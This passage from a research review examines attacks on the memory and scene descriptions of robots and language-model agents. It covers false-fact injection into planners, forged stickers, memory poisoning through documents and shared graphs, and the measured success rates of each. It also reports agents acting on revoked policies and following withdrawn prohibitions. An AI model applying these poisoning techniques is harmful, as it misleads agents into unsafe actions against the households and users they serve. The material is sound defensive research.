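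The experimenters also placed the sticker where the robot would see it, at camera height, unobstructed and facing the direction from which the robot would probably come. The paper calls the viewing conditions uncontrolled, but this is true only in that nobody adjusted them once the robot was moving. A visitor could also choose a good spot, but would have to know the robot's usual routes and guess what people will ask for. The paper reports no runs with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the text. It proposes defenses, including a fresh check just before the grasp, but does not test them.

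### Rewriting the planner's description of the scene

Liu, Wang and colleagues start from a scene description that is already false. At each step t, the planner in their experiments receives

S_t = ⟨O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t⟩

O_t lists the objects and their attributes, and R_t lists the relations between them, so together they contain much the same information as a scene graph. Q_t describes what the robot can do with each object and which stage the task has reached, and F_t is feedback on earlier actions. The planner π uses this description, S_t, and the user's instruction U to produce a plan A_t = π(U, S_t), which the robot's control software carries out.

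The attack, called Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI), changes only the entries that matter for the attacker's goal. The changed entries must keep their usual format and agree with each other. They must not mention objects absent from the scene or actions the robot cannot perform, or contain orders to the planner. The attack does not change the user's instruction, the planner or the real positions of objects. For example, the attacker could change the description to place Anna's mug in the bathroom, but could not move the mug itself.

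In the paper's simulated examples, a robot told to pick up bread picked up a tomato, a robot arm moved the wrong block, and a third robot put down a cup instead of a book.

The team tested the attack in three simulated environments. In ProgPrompt, the planner writes a short program for a household task. In VoxPoser, a language model guides a robot arm by building three-dimensional maps of where the arm should move. AI2-THOR simulates indoor rooms with objects a robot can handle. For comparison, the team also tried command-style injection, which puts the same goal into the scene description as an order to the planner. They also tried several older attacks that use misleading suffixes or jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

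The study measured success at two levels. An attack succeeds at the planning level if the plan adopts the attacker's goal, and at the execution level if that goal is true in the environment at the end. Both rates have the same denominator:

planning success = N_plan / N_clean

execution success = N_final / N_clean

N_clean is the number of tasks the system solved without an attack. N_plan is the number of tasks in which the attack changed the plan as intended, and N_final is the number in which the attacker's goal was met.

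With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the planner, false facts succeeded on average in 99.12% of these tasks at the planning level and 45.75% at the execution level. Command-style injection succeeded in 80.49% at the planning level and 34.62% at the execution level. The table shows the false-fact results for all three models tested, as percentages, with planning success before the slash and execution success after it.

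| Planning model | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.00 / 47.06 | 97.37 / 42.11 | 100.00 / 48.08 | 99.12 / 45.75 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 98.18 / 63.64 | 91.38 / 41.38 | 47.62 / 34.29 | 79.06 / 46.44 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91.11 / 44.44 | 100.00 / 48.39 | 100.00 / 50.49 | 97.04 / 47.77 |

Some of these percentages are based on few tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system solved 25.33% of the VoxPoser tasks without an attack. That figure and most of the others are consistent with 150 tasks per environment, which would mean 38 solved tasks in VoxPoser and an execution success of 16 out of 38.

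The team also ran each task with harmless text of similar length and style. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system solved slightly more of its original tasks with this text than with no added text, so adding text does not by itself explain the results.

The figures apply only once the false entry is in place. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention deceived sensors, faulty maps and corrupted caches as possible causes, but do not commit to any of them or measure how often they occur. The 99.12% shows that this planner nearly always acted on a well-made false entry, but it does not measure how often an attacker could plant one. Multiplying it by the 67.8% from the sticker experiment would not give a combined rate, because the sticker figure already includes the robot's decision and its grasp, and that robot used a fixed controller instead of a language-model planner.

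ESTI also differs from a poisoned store in how long the false fact lasts. When the attack targets the initial description, it changes only what the planner reads before its first plan, and the system produces later descriptions as usual. A poisoned map would supply the same false fact each time the robot replanned, so a stored error might be more effective than these figures suggest, though the study did not test this.

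### Which false facts changed the plan

The team removed parts of the attack one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The figures match those from the AI2-THOR tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the full attack had 100.00% planning success and 48.08% execution success.

Success rates fell the most when the false information no longer had to fit the field that held it, so that, for example, a claim about an object's location could appear among the feedback on past actions. Planning success dropped to 12.50% and execution success to 6.73%. When the changed entries could contradict each other, the rates were 37.50% and 25.00%. The full attack also checks, just before it changes the description, that the objects are still available and the planned actions still possible. Removing this check made little difference (98.08% and 44.23%), probably because the team had already limited the tests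 to goals the robot could achieve in the scene.

Knowing the format therefore matters for someone who edits a robot's records directly. Someone who deceives the camera, as in the sticker attack, may not need to, because the robot automatically stores the wrong label in the right field.

A false entry about an object may conflict with the true entries around it in the scene graph, which could make an attack harder. For example, if the graph labels the drain cleaner "dish soap" but still lists it as "corrosive", the planner has evidence that the label is wrong. But the experiment tested conflicts among entries the attack had changed, so it is uncertain whether correct neighbouring entries would protect the robot as well.

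The models differed most in how they handled orders. In AI2-THOR, command-style injection had a planning success of 88.46% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.83% with Qwen-3.6-Plus, while false facts had a planning success of 100.00% with both. So a planner that ignores orders in its scene description can still be completely exposed to false facts. This makes sense because a planner needs the positions and properties of objects to do its job, but does not need to obey orders it finds in the scene.

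GPT-5.6-luna was harder to mislead in the same environment, AI2-THOR, where false facts had a planning success of 47.62%. Their planning success against this model was much higher in ProgPrompt (98.18%) and VoxPoser (91.38%). The paper does not explain the difference.

False facts may also be harder to notice from the robot's behaviour. The team measured how much each attack changed the sequence of actions from a normal run. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, false facts changed the sequence less than command-style injection did (a score of 3.01 versus 4.59) but achieved the attacker's goal in more tasks (47.06% versus 32.15%). A monitor that looks for unusual sequences would probably miss more false-fact attacks than command-style ones, because the robot does something close to its normal job but with the wrong object.

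### From a misled plan to a completed action

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than half of the misled plans did not achieve the attacker's goal. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, some plans left out actions or included impossible ones, and others failed because an object was out of reach or a necessary earlier step had not happened. Checking only the plans would therefore overstate how often this attack changes the physical scene.

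The simulated robots often failed at their ordinary tasks too, so this gap is not a safety feature. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and no attack, the system solved 45.33% of tasks in ProgPrompt and 25.33% in VoxPoser. A more capable robot would presumably complete more of its plans, both good and bad.

The comparison with command-style injection also suggests that the losses between planning and execution depend more on the robot than on the attack. Average execution success divided by average planning success is about 46% for false facts and 43% for commands, so once a plan was wrong, the robot was about as likely to complete it under either attack. False facts did better overall mainly because they changed more plans. The averages for the three models are consistent with this. Planning success ranged from 79.06% to 99.12%, while execution success stayed between 45.75% and 47.77%.

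In another experiment, the gap between attempted and completed actions almost disappeared. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, used GPT-4o-mini to control simulated robots in an AI2-THOR kitchen. To make the robots break a mug and an egg, they inserted hostile text either into the task instruction or into the robot's observations, where it stood in for a printed notice that the robot might read. The share of these actions that the model attempted differed from the share that the simulator carried out by an average of only 0.02.

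This is partly because they recorded an attempt only once the model chose an action for the robot, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues judged the whole plan, including steps that the robot might never reach. Breaking a mug is also a simple action with few requirements.

The attacker had less success with a longer goal, getting the robot to put a knife in a microwave, which took four dependent steps. The average completed share for text in the observations fell to 0.15, from 0.63 for the mug and egg. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's difficulty in keeping up the sequence. They ran each condition only five times, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but each additional step plausibly gives an attack another chance to fail. Several of the dangers in Anna's house need only one wrong movement. Driving across a landing that the map marks as floor is one of these, so the gap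 that Liu, Wang and colleagues found might give little protection there.

An attack can also do harm without achieving its goal. In ten of Nagaraja and colleagues' runs, the robot had to put food in the fridge, and the inserted text falsely reported a fault with the fridge and proposed another place for the food. The robot put no food in the fridge in any of the ten runs, and in nine it did not do what the attacker wanted either. Those nine would count as failed attacks if measured by execution success, even though the food was left unrefrigerated.

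*MomentMem* (2026) found a similar split between choosing and acting in a system that stores selected camera frames while it handles objects. When the researchers altered object positions in the stored frames, the robot's choice of target responded to the change, even when it then failed to handle the object. They used ten scenes per task, edited the frames directly instead of testing a route an attacker could use, and did not carry the frames into another task. The experiment is still useful evidence about memory because there was no misleading object in the room that could have fooled the camera again.

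### A humanoid robot with a hand-written scene

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on a physical humanoid robot. They told it to follow a set route once and return to the start. It did so when given a correct scene description, but when given a false one, it left the route midway and walked towards a computer.

The planner received no camera images, so the researchers looked at the room and wrote the scene description by hand, once correctly and once with false information. The trial shows that a false description can change where a physical robot walks, but not that a robot's own perception or map would produce such a description. The paper does not report the number of trials, so there is no success rate to compare with the simulations.

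### No experiment on a later task

No published experiment appears to have planted a false entry in a robot's stored scene, ended the task and then measured the robot's behavior in a later task. This sequence is central to a memory poisoning attack on a long-running robot, so the evidence for such attacks is still indirect. The 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* found that only 2 of the 58 attacks it collected directly concerned memory and other stored context. It lists measures of persistence across tasks among the topics that need more work.

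Studies outside robotics provide evidence that false entries in an agent's memory can affect its later behavior. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an attacker planted instructions in a software agent's memory, and they influenced a later session. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that explored a virtual island and wrote notes for themselves. After 30 hours, some of them did worse on new one-hour tasks than agents with no experience of the island, and the researchers suspect that false beliefs in the notes were the cause. When the researchers erased every mention of one technique from copies of three agents' notes, the agents' later abilities changed accordingly. The study had no attacker, and the notes were text files instead of maps, but the erasures show that what an agent stored affected its later performance.

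*Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result from a physical robot. A four-legged Spot robot remembered where it had seen a red stool. The researchers took the stool away, and the robot went back and failed to find it. They then asked for the stool again, with the robot at each of three starting points. A version of the software that kept no record of failed checks between tasks chose the old location as its next destination all three times. The trials ended with that choice, so the researchers did not measure how much time the robot would have wasted.

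The stool's entry was stale rather than poisoned, since the robot had seen the stool there earlier. A planted location might well have the same effect, but before this system uses a remembered location as a destination, a vision-language model looks for the object in the image stored with that location. An attacker would therefore probably need both a false coordinate and a stored image in which the model finds a stool.

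## Experiments with outdated maps and revoked rules, without an attacker

Experiments with stale entries measure the harm a poisoning attack could do once a system trusts a wrong entry, but not how easily an attacker could plant one.

Some of these experiments include thousands of trials, far more than the attacks on robots' stored scenes. Most of them test language models on text, without a robot.

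### Ice that has turned into a hole

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. About a quarter of the cells in its 8 × 8 grid are holes. A language model chooses one move at a time and has 50 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. Stepping into a hole ends the run and counts as a death.

The model's memory consists of 64 short statements, one for each cell, which mark the cell as safe or dangerous. All of them were correct for the original grid. The researchers then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. Entry i is stale at time t if

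h(c_i) ≠ h(g_t(p_i))

where c_i is the type of cell stored in the entry, p_i is its position and g_t is the grid at time t. The function h is 1 for a hole and 0 for any other cell.

The study had three levels of change. Scattered changes before the run left 9.4% of entries stale on average, and clustered changes before the run left 14.1% stale. When changes happened during the run, the stale share reached 14.3% by the end.

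At every level, the prompt for each move included a correct description of the entire current grid. The researchers varied only the memory. Depending on the run, the model had all 64 original entries, none of them, or only those that passed a check.

With clustered changes, GPT-4o reached the goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4% when it had the full memory, compared with 28.8% and 28.0% when it had no memory. Each figure covers 250 runs, five on each of 50 maps. The stale memory made the model 2.7 times as likely to die, although its prompt listed every hole it stepped into.

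GPT-4o's fatal runs were shorter with the full memory (8.5 moves on average) than with no memory (12.7), which suggests that the model was following the old map. In one example, the memory still marked a cell as safe after it had become a hole, and the model walked into it on its ninth move. When the researchers removed stale entries from the memory for the same map, the model went around the hole and reached the goal. With no memory, it survived but ran out of moves.

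Runs without memory often progressed slowly, so their lower death rate came partly from runs that never got far. GPT-4o ran out of moves in 43.2% of runs without memory according to the paper's main results, but in about 32% according to its appendix.

The other models died less often. The table shows the percentages for clustered changes, with success before the slash and deaths after it. The last column gives the results with an audit, in which the model compared the memory with the current grid, ten entries at a time, and the software removed the entries the model judged stale.

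| Model | Full stale memory | No memory | Audited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 / 74.4 | 28.8 / 28.0 | 32.8 / 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.4 / 49.6 | 53.6 / 30.0 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.0 / 12.0 | 80.0 / 8.0 | 82.0 / 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.8 / 21.6 | 83.2 / 1.6 | 83.2 / 10.0 |

Across the four models and three levels, the full memory led to more deaths than no memory in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was GLM-5.1 with changes during the run, where deaths were 3.2% with the full memory and 4.8% without it.

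The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is the extreme case. Small differences in the lower rows mean little. All of Qwen3.6-Plus's rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the five runs on each map usually ended the same way, so the gap between 12.0% and 8.0% may come from only two maps. The paper does not explain why GLM-5.1's success rates with no memory and with audited memory are identical at all three levels.

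### What removing the stale entries achieved

When GPT-4o reviewed all 64 memory entries in a single pass before the run, it still died in 66.0% of runs with clustered changes. Auditing them in batches of ten reduced this to 31.6%.

Sun and Zhang also tested an ideal filter, which used the true grid to remove exactly the stale entries. With clustered changes or changes during the run, it raised GPT-4o's success by 18 to 24 percentage points compared with using the full memory. The learned audit came within two points of the ideal filter at every level, so better detection would have added almost nothing for this model and grid.

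GPT-4o failed in about two thirds of its runs with clustered changes even under the ideal filter. Sun and Zhang conclude that the remaining problem is mostly the model's choice of moves. The ideal filter's results are the better evidence for this, because that filter missed nothing. They also point out that when the model died on a changed cell after an audit, the audit had scored above 0.9 on that map. But a high score for a whole map does not prove that the audit removed the entry for the fatal cell, and in the appendix they attribute many of the failures to missed entries.

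Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with no memory than with an audited one at all three levels. This is unsurprising because the game's prompt describes every cell, so a correct memory adds no information. A household robot, by contrast, can't see through walls, and Yan and colleagues' robots found far fewer targets without memory than with it. Discarding such a robot's map would therefore improve safety mainly by making the robot less useful.

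### When the model has to look

The audit worked well partly because the current grid was available as text. Sun and Zhang repeated the checks with the grid as a colored image and scored them by F1, which is 1 when an audit finds every stale entry and flags no others. GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and GLM all averaged above 0.88 with text. With images, Qwen still scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.134, GPT-4o's fell by 0.598, and GLM scored 0.067.

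GLM's errors would be hard for a robot's software to catch. The model reported full confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments on maps with scattered or clustered changes, so a rule that accepts only confident judgments would have accepted every mistake among them. It also often described a cell as the memory recorded it instead of as it appeared in the picture. GLM flagged 4.5% of the "safe" entries for cells that had become holes and 5.0% of the "safe" entries that were still correct, while Claude flagged 92.5% and 1.4%, respectively.

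In a small trial with images, the full stale memory was sometimes better than none. GLM never reached the goal without memory, but with all 64 entries it succeeded in 6.7% to 23.3% of runs, depending on the level of change. GPT-4o also did better with the full memory at every level. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the study reports only success rates for this trial, not deaths. The results make sense because most of the entries were still correct and the models could barely read the picture. The finding that a stale memory is worse than no memory therefore applies when a system has a complete and readable view of its surroundings.

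A robot could be worse or better off than the player in FrozenLake. Its planner may have no current view of the cellar stairs when it chooses a route, so it would have no correct description to compare with a false entry. But the robot may also have a drop sensor or a filter that uses live depth readings, neither of which the player had.

### What ordinary change costs at home

In a household, a stale entry usually makes the robot search longer. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which one resident fell ill and, as a result, glasses, laptops and other belongings moved to new places. The robot had to find objects by looking in at most three rooms, and nobody told it about the illness.

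On the first day of the illness, the robot chose the right room first for only about a third of the questions about objects that had moved. Accuracy recovered during the illness because the robot kept seeing things in their new places. Objects that had moved to a different room were the hardest to find. In a separate run with three homes, a robot that searched each object's known rooms, starting with the most recent, succeeded in only 6 of 27 searches for such objects on that first day. The researchers did not measure physical danger, and failing to find an object such as a glass is usually harmless.

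The survey *Physical AI* reports a similar drop in performance on pick-and-drop tasks. In changing surroundings, a system with a static map completed 30% of them, while DynaMem, which updates its map as it works, completed 70%.

The changes in the homes came from people moving their belongings, while those in the ice game often made safe ground lethal. In one breakdown of the maps with clustered changes, 436 of 557 stale entries marked a hole as safe. The game had no attacker, but its errors were much more dangerous than those a family would normally cause, so its death rates should not be read as estimates for an ordinary home.

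### Permissions that somebody withdrew

A stale rule can be more dangerous than a stale location, because a robot may be unable to see that a permission has lapsed. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied stale rules using software agents that retrieve company policies from memory. Many memory systems keep old facts for the record and mark them as invalid, and the researchers asked whether the mark has any effect when an agent later retrieves the policy.

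The researchers wrote nine scenarios. In eight, an older policy allowed something that its replacement forbade, such as releasing software after a single review or sending personal data to outside companies. In the ninth, the revoked text was a direct instruction to grant access. In each scenario, an agent asked an ordinary question, received the text of the stored records, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The text came without dates or validity marks, so an agent that received both policies could not reliably tell which was in force.

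Each version of a memory system went through 810 trials, with nine language models and ten trials for each combination. In two versions, the revoked policy reached the agent every time and ranked above its replacement. The agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with one version and 42.1% with the other, or 699 of 1,620 trials overall.

The results split sharply by whether the agent's prompt contained a separate safety rule:

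| Scenarios | Unsafe actions | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule in the prompt | 81.0% of 720 | 86.7% of 540 |
| Safety rule forbids the action | 12.9% of 900 | 4.6% of 720 |

The outlier in the first row is the instruction to grant access. The outlier in the second row is a scenario about deleting backups, which accounted for 83 of the 116 unsafe actions. The safety rule in that scenario allowed an exception with written approval, and the revoked policy was worded as taking precedence over other rules. Either feature could explain the high rate.

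Shen and colleagues never ran the same scenario with and without a safety rule in the prompt, so the rule may not account for the whole difference between 81.0% unsafe actions without it and 12.9% with it. Some of the forbidden actions also look harmful in themselves. No agent deleted the audit logs, for example, probably because the models avoid such actions even without a rule. Anna's old permission to stack boxes in the hall looks harmless unless one knows that her father uses a walking frame, so a model's general caution might not help much there.

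The policies' wording probably contributed to the high rates. The researchers observe that the revoked policies tended to use more absolute language than their replacements, which helped them rank first in the search results. The researchers wrote both versions, so other policies might give different rates.

### Where the withdrawal gets lost

Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems in two ways. In the first, they wrote the old and new policies directly in each system's own format, marking the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. In the second, they gave each system ordinary text about the change, from which it had to infer that the old policy no longer applied.

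| Memory system | Direct entry | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the revoked policy by default | Marked it as revoked in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withheld it by default, returned it after a change of setting | Kept both policies and marked neither |
| langmem | Deleted it | Kept both policies and marked neither |
| cognee | Deleted it | Kept both policies and marked neither |
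| Zep | Does not support this kind of entry | Marked it in 6 of 9 scenarios but hid the mark from applications |

The 43.1% average covers Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with one setting changed. With its default setting, mem0 withheld the revoked policy, and none of the 810 trials ended in the unsafe action. After the change, 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model became less safe, and none became safer.

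A filter that excluded marked records before retrieval eliminated unsafe actions in all 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, since the agent still could not identify the outdated fact. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents, which broke the current policy in 120 of 240 evaluations when they acted on a saved copy and in 1 of 240 when they reread the policy first.

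The filter works only if someone has marked the old rule correctly, and the last column of the table shows how often it fails when people describe a change in ordinary text. Anna, for example, would tell the robot to stop leaving boxes in the hall rather than set an expiry date on the old rule. With ordinary text, agents using Zep took the unsafe action in 364 of 810 trials. The researchers wrote a program to find contradictory records and withhold the older one, but it reduced this only to 315.

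An early version of that program used the order of the search results to decide which record was newer. On a system that provided no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100%.

Filtering out the old rule may also come too late if an agent has already acted on it. In a further test on Graphiti, when an agent chose the unsafe action, the researchers saved its decision as a new record. These records had no revocation mark, and even with the filter on, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. The rate was 7.5% when the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake, which discarded most of them. A robot that logs "stacked the boxes in the hall" as a successful task could likewise preserve Anna's permission after she has withdrawn it.

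Choosing an unsafe action is also easier than carrying it out. When Shen and colleagues gave agents simulated tools in four other scenarios, the agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. The scenarios differ too much to compare this figure directly with 43.1%. Liu, Wang and colleagues' simulations suggest that a robot would also have trouble carrying out an unsafe plan, since misled plans were more common than completed actions.

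### Restrictions that no longer apply

An outdated rule can also make a system too cautious. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six one-line business memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory contained a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. In the main experiment, the models checked the prohibition's source in 20.1% of episodes and followed the prohibition in 77.3% of the episodes where it no longer applied.

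The models could apply the correction, but they mostly used their two lookups on other memories. When the experimenter made sure that one lookup went to the prohibition, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. A household robot that does not recheck an old restriction might likewise keep avoiding a bathroom after the floor has dried, and an attacker who wanted to deny the family a service could benefit from this.

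One test of changing rules is closer to robotics. In *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots learned where objects belong from yes-or-no verdicts on their placements, and the hidden rule sometimes changed without notice. The paper's method relies on stored verdicts when a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one. It asked fewer questions than language-model agents with lasting memory, but some of those agents made fewer wrong placements after a change. *CRAFT* describes reliable adaptation to such changes as unsolved and makes no claim about safety.

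### Changes that nobody announces

Anna may never withdraw her permission. She might only mention that her father is coming home with a walking frame, and expect the robot to understand that the hall has to stay clear. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier belief without openly contradicting it.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. A user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new Portland apartment, for example. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another. A user who cycles to work breaks a leg, so advice about the commute should change even though the user has said nothing new about cycling. The researchers hid the two remarks in long conversation histories and asked three questions about each scenario:

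- One asked directly whether the old belief still held.
- Another took the old belief for granted, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day.
- The last asked for ordinary help, such as a commute plan, that would be wrong if the system still relied on the old belief.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing models and memory systems, with 55.2% of answers correct. GPT-5.4 reached 15.7%, and most of the dedicated memory systems scored below 10%. These models all predate the summer of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

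Gemini's answers often reflected a change when the question asked about it directly, but usually did not when the question assumed the old belief. In the scenarios about a single fact, Gemini answered 92.0% of the direct questions correctly, but only 30.0% of those with a false assumption. In the scenarios where one change undermined another belief, it answered 69.0% and 14.0% correctly. Its accuracy on requests for ordinary help fell in between, at 71.0% in the first set of scenarios and 55.0% in the second.

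The questions with a false assumption are particularly relevant to household robots, because people give orders that contain such assumptions. A visitor who says "put these boxes in the hall with the others" assumes that boxes may go there. These results suggest that a model might carry out the order even if it could correctly explain why the hall must stay clear.

Memory systems often find the new information but still answer incorrectly. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but its final answer was wrong in 99.0% of those cases. When new information arrived, LightMem usually found the related old memory as well, but marked only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update.

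Chao and colleagues also built a system that decides which older beliefs to retire as soon as new information comes in. With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, it got 68.0% of the answers right, compared with 8.7% for the same model alone. It did worst on the requests for ordinary help, scoring 32.0% and 43.0% on the two kinds of scenario. A robot's tasks resemble these requests most, so the overall score probably overstates how well the system would protect a household.

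### From accidental errors to chosen ones

These experiments suggest that attacks could work, because a system that acts on an outdated entry will usually also act on one planted by an attacker, unless it checks where the entry came from. They are less reliable for estimating how much harm an attack would do, because an attacker can choose the entry.

Let H_i be the probability of harm if entry i is wrong, and p_i the probability that entry i is the one ordinary change has made wrong. The expected harm from one accidental error is then

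p_1H_1 + p_2H_2 + … + p_nH_n

An attacker who could falsify any single entry would choose the one with the largest H_i, which is never smaller than this average. The difference can be large. In the revocation study, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials on average, but the rate was 0% for deleting audit logs and 94.4% for exporting personal data. An attacker who knew this would restore only the old export policy.

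Even under this formula, however, attacks could produce lower rates than those measured. In the ice game, about nine entries were wrong at once, so a single planted entry, even one directly on the route, could do less damage than the whole cluster. A real attacker can change only the entries within reach and may not know which tasks the robot will receive.

Ordinary change tends to leave evidence that helps a robot correct itself. Wang and Srivastava's simulated robot, for example, often saw a moved object in its new room within hours. An attacker could avoid this correction by falsifying an entry the robot rarely checks. An attacker who can edit the store could also delete the rule that replaced a revoked one. The agents in the revocation study could see both policies, and they would probably have followed the old one more often if they had seen only that one.

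Protection against accidents may also fail against an attacker, and vice versa. The filter that eliminated unsafe actions in the revocation study relied on accurate marks, which someone with access to the store could remove. A check on where a record came from might detect a planted rule but would accept Anna's old permission, because she did give it.

The results carry over to robots better for rules than for maps. A grid game leaves out much of what determines whether a robot falls, including its sensors, its speed and the safety filter underneath the planner. The rule experiments are closer to a real robot because the stored constraints in Wu and colleagues' system are plain text that a language model reads before it plans, much as the software agents read their policies. A camera can show the robot that there are stairs ahead, but it can't show that Anna has withdrawn her permission,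 because the hall outside the father's bedroom looks the same either way.

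## Poisoning experiments on software agents, and what carries over to robots

The best evidence on how long a planted entry keeps working comes from software agents, programs in which a language model reads documents, uses tools and keeps notes from one conversation to the next. Researchers can plant a false note in one session and test whether it changes what the agent does in the next.

Early attacks of this kind assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. In AgentPoison (2024), whose targets included an autonomous driving agent, the attacker could put records directly into the agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentPoison succeeded in over 80% of attempts while poisoning less than 0.1% of the records. Newer attacks need only a document that the agent reads, an ordinary user account, or control over a picture.

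### Four stages of an attack

Suppose someone leaves a forged note in Anna's kitchen that allows boxes in the hall again. To cause harm, the robot has to store the permission, preserve its meaning when it merges or summarizes its records, retrieve it for a later task, and act on it. The probability that all of this happens is

P(success) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(R | W, S) × P(U | W, S, R)

W stands for writing, S for surviving consolidation, R for retrieval and U for use. The bar means "given that the earlier stages succeeded". Published success rates often cover different parts of this product, so they are hard to compare.

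Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured every stage of the attack. Their attacker could only publish text that an agent might come across, such as a product review. They combined three agent frameworks with four memory systems and drew 300 tasks from public memory tests. Each memory already held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers.

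On average, the agents stored an entry that preserved the attacker's goal in 76.1% of cases and did what the attacker wanted in 73.4%, compared with 0.35% without poisoning. Most failed attacks therefore failed because the agent did not store such an entry. When it did store one, it nearly always retrieved the entry and acted on it.

Changes at one stage can also reduce success at another. Zang and colleagues examined four earlier attacks and found that rewording the text to make it easier to retrieve reduced the rate of successful writes to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also rephrased what they stored, which lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version.

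### How readily an agent writes things down

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a June 2026 study, compared six classes of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the same language model. The attacker could influence only outside material, such as documents, emails and tool output, and could not edit the memory or pose as the user. In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent performed a task that involved the hostile material. The researchers then inspected its memory and gave it a related request in a new session.

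The study reports an average attack success rate of 50.46%, but this counts only writing. An attack succeeds as soon as the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, even if the agent never follows it. The second measure, the retrieval success rate (RSR), averaged 41.05%. Despite its name, it measures later behavior:

RSR = (1/N′) × Σ Judge(a_i, t_i)

N′ is the number of cases in which the write succeeded, a_i is the agent's response in the new session, and t_i is the planted instruction. Judge is 1 if a separate language model finds that the response reflects the instruction, and 0 otherwise. Because RSR leaves out failed writes, the success rate of the whole attack is the product of the two measures within each class, rather than either average. Each table cell gives the percentage written, the percentage of written entries that affected behavior, and the product.

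| Attack class | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text orders the agent to remember something | 18.25 / 44.23 / 8.1 | 42.67 / 86.33 / 36.8 |
| The order takes effect once the user agrees to something | 67.89 / 13.79 / 9.4 | 76.00 / 92.76 / 70.5 |
| Repetition makes a claim survive summarizing | 45.10 / 11.31 / 5.1 | 85.17 / 69.86 / 59.5 |
| A false fact looks worth keeping | 8.33 / 5.93 / 0.5 | 64.50 / 42.12 / 27.2 |
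| An invented record describes a past success | 31.67 / 11.72 / 3.7 | 73.33 / 35.45 / 26.0 |
| A saved procedure includes a harmful step | Not applicable | 58.33 / 61.67 / 36.0 |

The products average about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The combined averages of 50.46% and 41.05% don't show this gap. HERMES stores information more readily and loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Designing an agent to remember more therefore also makes it easier to poison.

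These rates come from a single language model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, web browsing and some other tasks, the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text labeled as external data, instead of letting the agent find it. A real agent might treat the same text differently.

Filters that look for hostile commands often missed attacks that contained no commands. The best one, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of the attacks with recognizable commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.50% of the rest. A robot's memory consists largely of plain facts about objects and places, so such a filter would probably miss many false entries in it.

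### When a graph keeps both versions

Consolidation can weaken a false entry by dropping details, but it can also make the entry more convincing. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a claim in their notes more confidently than the user had stated it. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

Graph memories add another step. The software extracts relations from a conversation and attaches them to entities that it already knows. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, attacked a graph memory that several users share. Their attacker had an ordinary account and sent one message, from which the software was supposed to extract a relation that conflicts with a true one:

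true relation: (a, r⁺, v⁺)

false relation: (a, r⁻, v⁻)

Both have the same entity a, but their values v⁺ and v⁻ contradict each other. The relation types r⁺ and r⁻ may have different names, but the memory treats them as equivalent or retrieves them together. For the bottle under Anna's sink, one entry could be "contains drain cleaner" and the other "holds dish soap". The graph accepts both, and the language model has to choose between them when it answers a question.

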